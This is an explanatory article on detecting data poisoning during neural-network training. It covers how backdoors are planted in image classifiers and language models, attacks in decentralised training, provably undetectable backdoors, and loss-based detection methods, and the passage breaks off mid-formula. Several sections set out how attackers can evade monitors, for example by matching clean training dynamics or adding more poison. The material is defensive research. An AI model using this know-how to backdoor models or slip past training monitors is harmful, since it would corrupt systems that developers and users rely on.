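# Monitoring Training Runs for Signs of Data Poisoning

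## What a training run records and how poisoned data enters it

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences into those that filter suspicious samples out of the data before training, those that work during training, and those that examine the finished model. Monitoring a training run belongs to the second group. A run may last an hour for a small image classifier or months for a large language model. It produces numbers throughout, and a monitor checks them for signs that the model is learning something its developers did not intend.

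Whether monitoring is worth doing depends mostly on how early it raises an alarm. An alarm is most useful before the model has acquired the corrupted behaviour. If it comes later, it should still come while the damage is easy to undo.

### One step of training

A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train it, a program takes a batch of examples (anything from a handful to several thousand), runs them through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one and close to zero when the two match. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Finally it moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, write the rule as

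$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla_W L(W_t; d)$$

where $W_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $d$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, for the size of the move. One application of the rule is a step, and the change in the weights is an update. A pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Image classifiers often train for a hundred epochs or more, while a large language model may meet most of its documents only once. Every so often the program also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume if something goes wrong.

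The gradient of a batch is normally the average of the per-example gradients, which describe how each example alone would change the weights. One poisoned example in a batch of 100 therefore contributes a hundredth of the update. Its effect can still build up over training, because clean examples push the weights in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas examples that carry the same poison tend to push them in the same direction each time.

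### The average and the individual

Engineers normally watch the aggregate loss, averaged over a batch or over the whole dataset. A loss trajectory is the loss of a single training example, recorded at successive points of training. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines it for example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as the list $(\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta_1), \ldots, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta_t))$, where $\theta_t$ denotes the weights at the $t$-th measurement.

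An invented example shows how much the average loss can hide. Suppose a training set has 1,000 images in ten categories, and an attacker has tampered with 10 of the images. A network that guesses at random starts with a loss of about 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten.

| After epoch | A typical clean image | A poisoned image | Average over all 1,000 | Average if all were clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
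| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.300 | 2.300 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 1.593 | 1.600 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.05 | 1.288 | 1.300 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 1.089 | 1.100 |

After the second epoch the poisoned images stand at 0.05 and the clean ones at 1.30, a gap that nobody could miss. The average has moved by little more than 0.01. If the losses of single images scatter with a standard deviation of about 1, the average over a batch of 100 images wobbles by about 0.1 through chance alone, roughly eight times as much as the poison moves it. (In this example the poisoned loss falls too fast. Some attacks produce the opposite, a loss that stays too high.)

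Something similar happens in runs with no attacker. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that models learn many things in sudden jumps, but that a single loss curve for all the data hides them because many sharp drops at different times add up to a smooth curve. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) similarly reports that models learned English subject-verb agreement in a series of jumps that were visible only when accuracy was split by type of sentence.

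Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their loss curves. The groups matched the positions of the digits, but the skill of carrying a digit appeared only when they also split each example's loss by the direction in which the weights were moving. This complicates monitoring, because even a single example's loss curve can combine several things learned at different times.

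Training an image classifier for a hundred epochs computes each image's loss a hundred times, so recording the loss trajectory takes almost no extra computation. A language model that sees each document once produces only one loss per document during training. Getting a trajectory means scoring the document again at later checkpoints, which requires extra computation.

### What poisoned examples look like

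A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, identifies BadNets, a 2017 method that works on images, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker takes a photograph of, say, an aeroplane, pastes a small white square into the bottom right-hand corner and changes the label to "bird". After training on enough such examples, the network associates the square with the label and will classify a picture of a lorry or a frog as a bird if it has the square.

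Ordinary testing does not reveal the poisoning. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues added a trigger patch to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The trained network classified 94.11% of normal test images correctly, about as many as a clean network does. The attack success rate, the share of test images with the patch that the network assigned to the attacker's category, was 99.42%.

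The same idea works in text without a label, because a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, then a trigger string, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random. A model that has learned from these documents writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. Unlike in the white square case, the loss on the gibberish stays high even after the model has fully learned to produce it, because random tokens can't be predicted. A monitor that checks only for suspiciously low loss would therefore miss this attack.

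A person who looks at the picture can spot a changed label, such as an aeroplane marked "bird". Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only the image and keeping its correct label. They also suit attackers who have no control over labelling. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but anti-virus software assigns the label. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but there are exceptions. Gao and colleagues tested Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, which is 25 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.

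Poisoning does not always involve a trigger. An availability attack aims to ruin the model for everyone, for instance by flipping labels in bulk, while a targeted attack aims to change the answer for a few chosen inputs. Availability attacks are easy to detect because they usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy, as NIST notes, and a large drop in those measures is the attacker's goal. A backdoor is designed to leave those measures unchanged, so the finer records of the run matter most for backdoors and targeted attacks.

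### Where the attacker stands

Most research assumes an honest trainer and untrustworthy data. Alex and colleagues assume attackers can alter both images and labels in part of the dataset, while the defender controls all of training. Companies that scrape the web or buy examples from many contributors are in roughly this position. The training records are reliable in this setting, so a logged loss of 0.05 is the example's actual loss, and monitoring consists of finding the examples whose records look suspicious.

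A dishonest machine or client in shared training is a different problem because the poison may never pass through a dataset the defender can inspect. In federated learning, many clients train on their own private data and send updates to a server, which combines them. Training a large model can also be split across machines in other ways. With data parallelism, each machine holds a full copy of the model and sends gradients. With pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few layers, passes its intermediate results (activations) forward, and passes gradients back. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that a corruption in a pipeline can start small and cross the alarm threshold only several stages later, so that suspicion falls on an honest machine. Their monitor compares each machine's signals with a running average of what that stage normally sends. They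 designed it to detect sabotage that disrupts training and found that weak attacks may go undetected. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact probably resembles a weak attack more than a strong one.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) shows that such backdoors are feasible. The attacker holds a single middle stage of the model and sees neither the readable input nor the output. It prepares a backdoored stand-in model, then gradually feeds the backdoor into the shared run. Some shared runs exchange things other than gradients or activations. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied organisations that swap adapters, which are small trainable additions to a common model. Without the paper's new defence, the attack succeeded 48–63% of the time on the attacker's neighbours. Blagoev, Ersoy and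 Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied reinforcement learning in which machines share written answers. Malicious answers raised the attack success rate to as high as 100% in as few as 50 iterations, which leaves a monitor very little time to detect the attack.

An insider who runs the training may also depart from the declared procedure. Seddik and colleagues describe a developer who reports that a step used one batch when it really used another, poisoned one. Liu and Sharma (2026) go further in *Training Witnesses* and assume that the trainer controls the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage. The trainer then supplies every loss curve, so a normal curve does not prove that the run was honest, and an auditor has to re-run some of the recorded steps and compare the results. An insider may not even need bad examples. NIST describes a supply-chain attack that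 manipulates the random numbers used in training to lower accuracy on chosen categories. Checking the data would not reveal this attack, because the data are clean.

### Acquisition point and lead time

The acquisition point is the moment in training from which the backdoor works reliably. Lead time is how long before that point the monitor raises its alarm, so a negative lead time means the alarm came too late. If the backdoor starts to work reliably at step 300, an alarm at step 220 has a lead time of 80 steps, and an alarm at step 420 has a lead time of −120 steps.

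Saying that an attack works "reliably" requires a threshold, and researchers choose different ones. Souly and colleagues count their gibberish attack as successful once the trigger raises perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. The choice matters less when the change is abrupt, as Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*. They studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Their teacher refused to answer whenever an image contained a faint textured patch. With the patch in 15% of the student's training images, attack success was low in the early steps, when a safety test would have found very little, then climbed to nearly 100% within the first 300 of 800 steps and stayed there.

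The point at which a student acquires the backdoor also varies by chance. In another of their settings, with the patch in 7.5% of the images, average attack success after 400 steps was 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 57.6 across three runs that differed only in their random seed. Those figures are possible only if two runs were close to 100% and one was close to zero, so two of the students had acquired the backdoor by step 400 and the third had not. A lead time measured on a single run should therefore have a wide margin of error.

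A defender cannot measure lead time in a real training run, because finding the acquisition point requires testing the model with the trigger, which only the attacker knows. The figure comes from experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves, and defenders have to use it as a guide to runs where they don't know whether there is a backdoor.

Many papers on detection don't report lead time, which is how early a monitor raises the alarm. They report the share of poisoned examples found and the share of clean examples wrongly flagged (the false positive rate), but a monitor can do very well on both and still raise the alarm far too late. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on a related problem, attacks on groups of AI agents as they work. It proposes judging early-warning detectors on lead time and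 false alarms instead of accuracy over the full run.

### Monitoring the run or training a trial model

Some monitors intervene during the training run that produces the model the developer intends to keep. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. Its method sets aside the examples with the lowest loss in the first part of training, then raises the loss on those examples in the second part so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and label. Unlearning is needed because, according to the paper, low loss identifies a backdoor example only once the model has learned it, by which time the backdoor may already be in place. The method is in effect designed for a lead time of zero or less, and it relies on a repair that takes little compute.

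Other methods train a trial model, use its records to find and remove suspect examples, then train again. BaDLoss, a defence by Alex and colleagues, does a short run on the full dataset, compares each example's loss trajectory with those of 250 examples known to be clean, discards the examples with the most distant trajectories, and retrains on the rest. Telltale, a method by Gao and colleagues, uses a much longer trial run. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, the trial lasted 120 epochs, and the method discarded the records from before roughly the 90th because poisoned and clean examples were easier to tell apart once learning had levelled off.

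Telltale starts its analysis long after the trial model has acquired its backdoor. This delay doesn't matter, because nobody will use the trial model and the model that matters has not begun training. For a monitor inside the run, "early" means before the acquisition point, or soon enough after it that going back to a checkpoint loses little training. For trial training, it means before the second run starts. The analysis always meets that deadline, so the hard question is how many poisoned examples the filter missed. A filter that catches 97% of 2,500 poisoned images leaves 75 behind. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* mentions attacks that still succeed with 50 or 100, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to backdoor language models of up to 13 billion parameters.

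Trial training also requires up to a whole extra run, which is inexpensive for a small classifier but very expensive for a frontier language model. It helps only when the poison is in the data. If an insider or a machine under an attacker's control corrupted the training process, the attacker can do the same to a new run on cleaned data. For this reason, Seddik and colleagues use "early detection" in a stricter sense. Their auditor checks each training step immediately after the trainer takes it, aiming to catch an attack at the step where it enters.

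## Theory: how large a trace poisoned data leaves

### Dilution in the average loss

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The weight of the poisoned part equals the poisoning rate, counted in whatever the average runs over: images for a classifier, tokens for a language model.

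A rough calculation with partly assumed figures, not a published result, gives a sense of scale. Take a batch of 4 million tokens and put in it one poisoned document of the kind Souly and colleagues used, with about 650 random tokens after the trigger. If those tokens come evenly from a vocabulary of 200,000, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1 in 200,000. That costs $\ln 200{,}000 \approx 12.2$ nats per token (the nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Assume that ordinary text costs 2 nats per token. The batch average then rises by

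$$\frac{650}{4{,}000{,}000} \times (12.2 - 2) \approx 0.0017 \text{ nats.}$$

Ordinary variation between batches is probably larger. If the batch holds 4,000 documents whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats (another assumption), the batch average varies by chance by $0.5/\sqrt{4{,}000} \approx 0.008$ nats, nearly five times the rise from the poisoned document.

The rise in loss stays below chance variation even if the assumptions change a little. A model that has not yet learned the backdoor assigns most of its probability to ordinary text after the trigger, so its loss on each random token is more than 12.2 nats, but even at 18 nats the batch average rises by only 0.0026. Souly and colleagues give the average total length of a poisoned document as 1,680 tokens. If the loss were 12.2 nats on every one of those tokens, the batch average would rise by 0.0043, still about half the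 chance variation.

Averaging over many batches would help only someone who already knew which ones were poisoned. On the same assumptions, they would have to average about 200 poisoned batches and compare the result with the average of a large number of clean ones before the rise reached three times the remaining noise. In a run of 260 billion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be scattered over 65,000 batches.

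An aggregate curve can therefore reveal large amounts of poisoned data, or smaller amounts that are clustered together. Around 14 of these documents in one batch would move the batch's average by three standard deviations. If a few hundred were spread through a long run, an engineer could not detect them from the curve.

The loss of the single document, however, stands out clearly, at 12 nats per token against 2. Harmless material such as encoded files also stands out, so a monitor would have to tell it apart from poison. Learning can't bring the loss of gibberish below 12.2 nats per token, which makes it an exception to the assumption behind many detection methods that a model learns poison quickly and the poison's loss then falls unusually low.

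### Why a backdoor should be easy to learn

If the average is nearly useless, monitoring depends on poisoned examples standing out one by one. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a reason to expect that they will. They call any yes-or-no property of an input a feature, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains a red square". For a given feature, let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples that have it, after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

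$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Without any poisoned examples, the model doesn't learn to link the trigger to the attacker's label, so $g(0)$ is low. If the attack works with $p$ poisoned examples, $g(p)$ is high, so $g$ rises by an average of $(g(p)-g(0))/p$ per example. Using fewer poisoned examples makes the trace in the average loss smaller, but each example then has to change the model more.

That much follows from the attack's success, but the trigger need not be stronger than everything else in the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore have to assume that, when a certain fraction of the poisoned examples is present, the trigger is stronger by some fixed amount than every other feature with equally many examples. They defend this assumption by pointing out that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better backdoor, so a defender would have no reason to flag the trigger first.

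To test the assumption, they trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attack settings on CIFAR-10, each on a random part of the poisoned dataset. From these they estimated how much every training image affects the model's output on every other. They checked how well the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Seven settings scored 97 or more. The resulting defence removes the images with the highest estimated strength and retrains the model. In one setting with 1.5% poison, accuracy on images carrying the trigger rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%.

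The eighth setting scored only 60.9. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so a network trained on half the dataset saw about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough for it to learn the backdoor fully, so one more poisoned image changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the score to 99.3. An attack can therefore evade this test by using more poison, although that makes it easier to see in the average.

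Strength measures the effect of one more example, which is not quite the same as speed of learning. The two are close when a model sees each document once, because the number of poisoned examples it has seen grows during the run. Single poisoned examples should then have the most influence around the acquisition point and very little long afterwards, so a monitor that looks for unusually influential examples would have to look early. This is an inference, because the curve $g(k)$ compares separately trained models, not successive moments of one run.

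A more basic difficulty is that natural features can be strong too. A few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, and a monitor may flag them. Khaddaj and colleagues also made a backdoor from an ordinary object by pasting computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to answer "cat". Some triggers need no attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate triggers from natural features without assuming something about the data or the attack.

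### Why a small share of poison is enough

The strength argument requires each poisoned example to have a large effect on the model when there are few of them. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) shows how this can happen in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data form two bell-shaped clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, moves those points a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction (the trigger), and gives them the other class's label. The question is how large $\alpha$ must be for the backdoor to work.

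For a linear classifier, the required trigger strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. Seddik and Seddik then add one squared term whose direction adapts to the data, the simplest version of how neural networks learn their own features. With this term, the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. The squared term becomes a detector for the trigger, and its contribution to the output on a triggered input grows as $\alpha^4$, while the linear contribution grows as $\alpha^2$. In a test based on handwritten digits, with $\pi$ at 1% and $\alpha$ at 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it.

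Clean accuracy barely changes in either case. The change is proportional to $\pi^2$, so at a poison share of 0.1% it is a constant times one millionth. The poison shifts the decision boundary by an amount proportional to $\pi$, but this makes the model slightly better on one class and slightly worse on the other, and the two effects nearly cancel in the average. Accuracy recorded separately for each class would therefore be more sensitive, though still a weak measure when poison is rare.

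The trace is clearer in the weights. The coefficient of the squared term is zero in a clean model and grows in proportion to $\pi$. A defender would know exactly where to look for it in this toy model, but not in a network with billions of weights. Seddik and Seddik solve for the fully trained model, so their result doesn't show whether the detector forms early or late in the run.

### How poison affects performance on clean text

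During training, engineers also test a language model on held-out clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how much worse poisoning makes that result, measured as the relative increase in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) over an otherwise identical model trained without poison.

They begin with a model that has reached the minimum of its clean loss. If the loss is smooth there, a poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the clean loss $R$ rises by

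$$R(\theta_\varepsilon) - R(\theta_0) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the difference between the poisoned and the clean gradients at the clean minimum, $H$ is the curvature of the training loss and $G$ is the curvature of the clean test loss. The damage grows with the square of the poison rate because the test loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small shift in the parameters hardly changes it. A poison rate of 0.1% would do a millionth of the damage that the formula gives for a rate of 100%.

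In real training runs, however, Halder and colleagues found that the damage followed an approximate power law $C\varepsilon^a$ in which $a$ was not a whole number. Under the smooth theory, only whole powers can occur. Stopping a run before the minimum adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is also a whole power. So they looked for a mechanism that breaks the smoothness.

The solvable model is a form of linear regression with a very large number of directions to learn. Each example carries information about only one direction. Most clean examples are modest in size, but a few are enormous. The probability that a clean example's size exceeds $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ means more extreme values. Poisoned examples have a shifted answer. The learner caps each example's influence at $\tau$. Raising the cap keeps more of the information from the rare, large clean examples,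 but it also lets poisoned examples have more influence. The best cap therefore depends on the poisoning rate, and this dependence produces fractional exponents.

There are two regimes. When data are ample, clean and poisoned examples both reach every direction, and the poison's pull on each is diluted to about $\varepsilon\tau$. The damage goes with the square of the combined error, and at the best cap it scales as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. When there are only a few examples per direction, most directions escape the poison altogether, but where it lands there is too little clean data to outweigh it. A share of directions proportional to $\varepsilon$ then has an error of about $\tau^2$ each, and the damage at the best cap scales as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. For $q = 2$ the difference is large:

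| Case | Damage scales as | Effect of cutting the poisoning rate 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss at its minimum | $\varepsilon^2$ | Damage falls 10,000-fold |
| Solvable model, ample data | $\varepsilon$ | Damage falls 100-fold |
| Solvable model, few examples per direction | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | Damage falls 10-fold |

Simulations of the model matched both exponents. At $q = 2$, the fitted exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as data became scarcer relative to the number of directions. For very heavy tails, with $q$ below about 1.24, the ample-data regime instead has the smaller exponent.

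An exponent below 2 is mildly good news for monitoring, because the effect of rare poison on clean text shrinks more slowly as the poisoning rate falls than the smooth theory predicts. It is unclear whether this holds for language models at very low poisoning rates. Halder and colleagues warn that their measured law may change there, because the two regimes behave differently as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

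They trained models with between 135 million and 1.29 billion weights, in the style of OLMo, a family of openly published language models. The poison was chat exchanges with a trigger followed by either random text or French, added at higher rates than a backdoor attack needs. Every 500 steps, they scored each model on clean text and compared it with a matching model trained without the poison, at the same step.

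Sensitivity to poison changed during training. In both smaller and larger models, the exponent started near 1, where doubling the poison doubles the damage. It then rose in the larger models but fell in the smaller ones towards 0, where the amount of poison makes little difference. At the end of the planned training, both the exponent and the constant $C$ were greater in larger models.

Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the cap. Training quickly settles the weights in directions where the loss curves steeply and reaches the flat directions late. Poison has the most influence in the flat directions, because a weak push moves the weights far there. As training time $T$ increases, the remaining clean error therefore shrinks as $T^{-\beta}$, while the poison's influence grows as $T^{\gamma}$. When these two effects dominate and balance, the exponent is $2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)$.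 Measurements on a model with 168 million weights found the many nearly flat directions that this account requires. Several of its other assumptions remain untested, and Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a hypothesis.

A threshold for suspicious damage that suits one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for another checkpoint or a larger model. A bigger obstacle is that measuring the damage requires a clean twin, and a developer who could train one would already have clean data and would not need the monitor. The experiments also measured the quality of clean text, not attack success, so they don't show whether the damage appears before or after the acquisition point.

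### A limit that applies to every monitor

Any monitor, however clever, works from records: losses, gradients, activations, or whatever else it collects. If poisoned runs produce records with the same statistical distribution as clean runs, it can only guess. More generally,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate} \le D$$

where both rates count whole runs, and $D$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, a number that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If $D$ is 0.05, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of clean runs can catch at most 6% of poisoned ones. An attacker who matches clean learning dynamics completely brings $D$ to zero and removes the signal.

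The bound depends on what the monitor records. If it records only aggregate loss, a lightly poisoned run looks almost like a clean one without any effort by the attacker, because the clean examples dilute the poison. An attacker who must match the loss trajectory and gradient of every example faces a much stricter requirement, since the poison still has to teach the model the backdoor. The hats show that poison can resemble a natural feature, but whether an attacker can match every record at once remains unsettled for data poisoning in ordinary neural networks.

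### Proofs of undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives proofs about a dishonest trainer, rather than someone who only supplies data. In its setting, a customer pays a company to train a classifier and receives the finished model.

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model changes its answer when an input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers, so testing the model will not expose the check. Someone who reads the weights might still notice it. More training may not remove it, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer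 can rebuild any network, with one additional layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

The second construction is hidden even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple kind of network in which the first layer is made of random numbers fixed at the start and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Any efficient method of telling them from numbers drawn without the pattern would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

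This second result matters for monitoring because the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and every loss and gradient is correct for those starting numbers. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every first-layer feature, which reverses the classification regardless of the trained output weights. The backdoor is in place before the first step, so monitoring the training steps can't give a positive lead time.

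The defence is to control the randomness as well as the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. The trainer must also prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, and producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. These measures help little when the customer relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the method.

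The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison data. Goldwasser and colleagues think such attacks would probably fail to meet their standard of undetectability, because existing defences can find statistical traces of poisoned examples inside the model. The second construction also doesn't extend to ordinary deep networks, where gradient descent changes the random starting weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave it to later work to determine whether a backdoor hidden in those weights could survive training and remain undetectable.

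## Experiments that look for examples learned too fast

If a trigger is a strong feature, a model should learn poisoned examples sooner than most clean ones, so their loss should fall sooner. Li and colleagues began their 2021 work on Anti-Backdoor Learning by testing this idea. They made nine poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the data poisoned by a different attack, and trained a small image classifier on each. In all nine cases, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly for the other three attacks, which were SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern, and FC and LBA, which shape the poison using a network's internal features.

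The loss on poisoned examples also fell faster when the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5% to 10%, and Li and colleagues found that stronger attacks were learned faster. They argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or needs more poison. But the link between strength and speed is loose, since SIG and LBA were among the attacks learned slowly and both still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

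### Holding the clean losses up

Li and colleagues rejected using this finding to delete the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs, for two reasons. Early in training, some poisoned images still have a high loss even though the average is low, and some attacks can succeed with only a few dozen poisoned images left in the data. From about epoch 20, many clean images also have a very low loss.

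To measure how bad the second problem is, they trained normally for 20 epochs on data with 10% BadNets poison, then took the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Only 26% of these were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random. The figure was 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

Their solution changes the loss that the network minimises in the first 20 epochs:

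$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sign}(\ell_i - \gamma)\,\ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss of example $i$ and $\gamma$ is a threshold, set at 0.5. When an example's loss is above 0.5, the sign is +1 and training lowers the loss as usual. When it is below 0.5, the sign is −1 and training raises the loss. As a result, the losses of clean examples stay near the threshold, while those of poisoned examples continue to fall past it.

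An invented batch of three images shows the mechanism:

| Image | Loss | Probability given to its label | Term in the sum | Direction of the push | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clean image | 1.20 | 0.30 | +1.20 | Down | 0.70 |
| Easy clean image | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.40 | Up | 0.33 |
| Poisoned image | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | Up | 0.05 |

The modified loss is (1.20 − 0.40 − 0.05) / 3 = 0.25, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. The last column is one minus the probability, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the network's score for that label. The upward push on the poisoned image is only about a seventh of the push on the easy clean one. Li and colleagues say the poisoned examples escape because their loss drops quickly. Based on this arithmetic, a second reason may be that the modified loss pushes only weakly on an example far below the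 threshold.

With the threshold at 0.5, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all poisoned on all three datasets. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 did equally well, although 1.5 made training less stable. But on CIFAR-10, that 1% was only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images, so the method has to remove the backdoor by unlearning.

### The alarm comes after the backdoor

Low loss appears only once the model has learned the poison, so the warning comes late. Li and colleagues isolated the suspicious examples at epoch 20. If a loss near zero after two epochs means that the backdoor already works, that is about 18 epochs late. They also tried isolating at epoch 10, which would still be about eight epochs late. After isolating the examples, the method trains on the full dataset, poison included, for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy before unlearning the backdoor in the last 20.

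More frequent measurements might shorten the delay. A monitor that records each image's loss once per epoch gets two readings before the loss on poisoned images is close to zero. However, monitoring probably can't give a warning far in advance, because the signal appears only as the model learns the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers added a simple side branch to an image classifier, running from the input straight to the final layer, and measured the ratio of the gradients reaching the branch to those reaching the main network. Before training, the ratio was about 1 for both poisoned and clean images. Within six epochs, it had risen above 20 for images poisoned with the BadNets attack and above 1,000 for those poisoned with SIG, while it stayed near 1 for clean images.

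The difference between the branches is also temporary. Zhu and colleagues note that, without intervention, the main network eventually learns the backdoor too. Their defence adds loss terms that keep the backdoor in the side branch, and deletes that branch after training. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, this cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.44% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. The defence relies on fast learning but doesn't need to identify which examples are poisoned, so lead time doesn't apply in the usual sense.

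### How much of the poison has a low loss

Precision on BadNets is a poor guide to precision on other attacks. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) tested the isolation stage of Anti-Backdoor Learning on several attacks against ResNet-18. The table gives the results for the attacks that poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images). The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

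| Attack | Poisoned images found | False positive rate | Precision | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 94.8% | 0.68% | 88% | 131 |
| Dynamic (a different trigger for each image) | 93.0% | 1.42% | 78% | 175 |
| Trojan (a trigger optimised to excite certain neurons) | 88.4% | 2.18% | 68% | 289 |
| Blend (a faint second image) | 87.7% | 0.64% | 88% | 308 |
| Refool (a fake reflection) | 87.5% | 0.65% | 88% | 313 |

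These rates imply that the method flagged between 5% and 6.5% of the dataset, rather than the usual 1%. Flagging more images catches more of the poisoned ones but lowers precision. If used as a filter before retraining, the method would still leave more than 100 poisoned images in every case.

Chen and colleagues argue that a single cut by loss performs poorly because some poisoned images keep a high loss, while clean images from easier classes also have a low loss. Their method therefore uses loss only at the extremes. It trains for 200 epochs with the same modified loss, treats the 1% of images with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean, and separates the rest by the network's internal activations. Even when they deliberately filled 80% of the supposedly poisoned group with clean images, the method found at least 99.7% of the poison in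 all five attacks they tried.

### The same idea in text classifiers

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, carried the idea over to text. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, for three epochs on classification tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. In most experiments, 20% of the training texts were poisoned. After each epoch, they recorded the probability $p$ that the model gave to each text's label, and then averaged a transformed version of it over the $E$ epochs:

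$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \frac{1}{1 - p_{e,i}}$$

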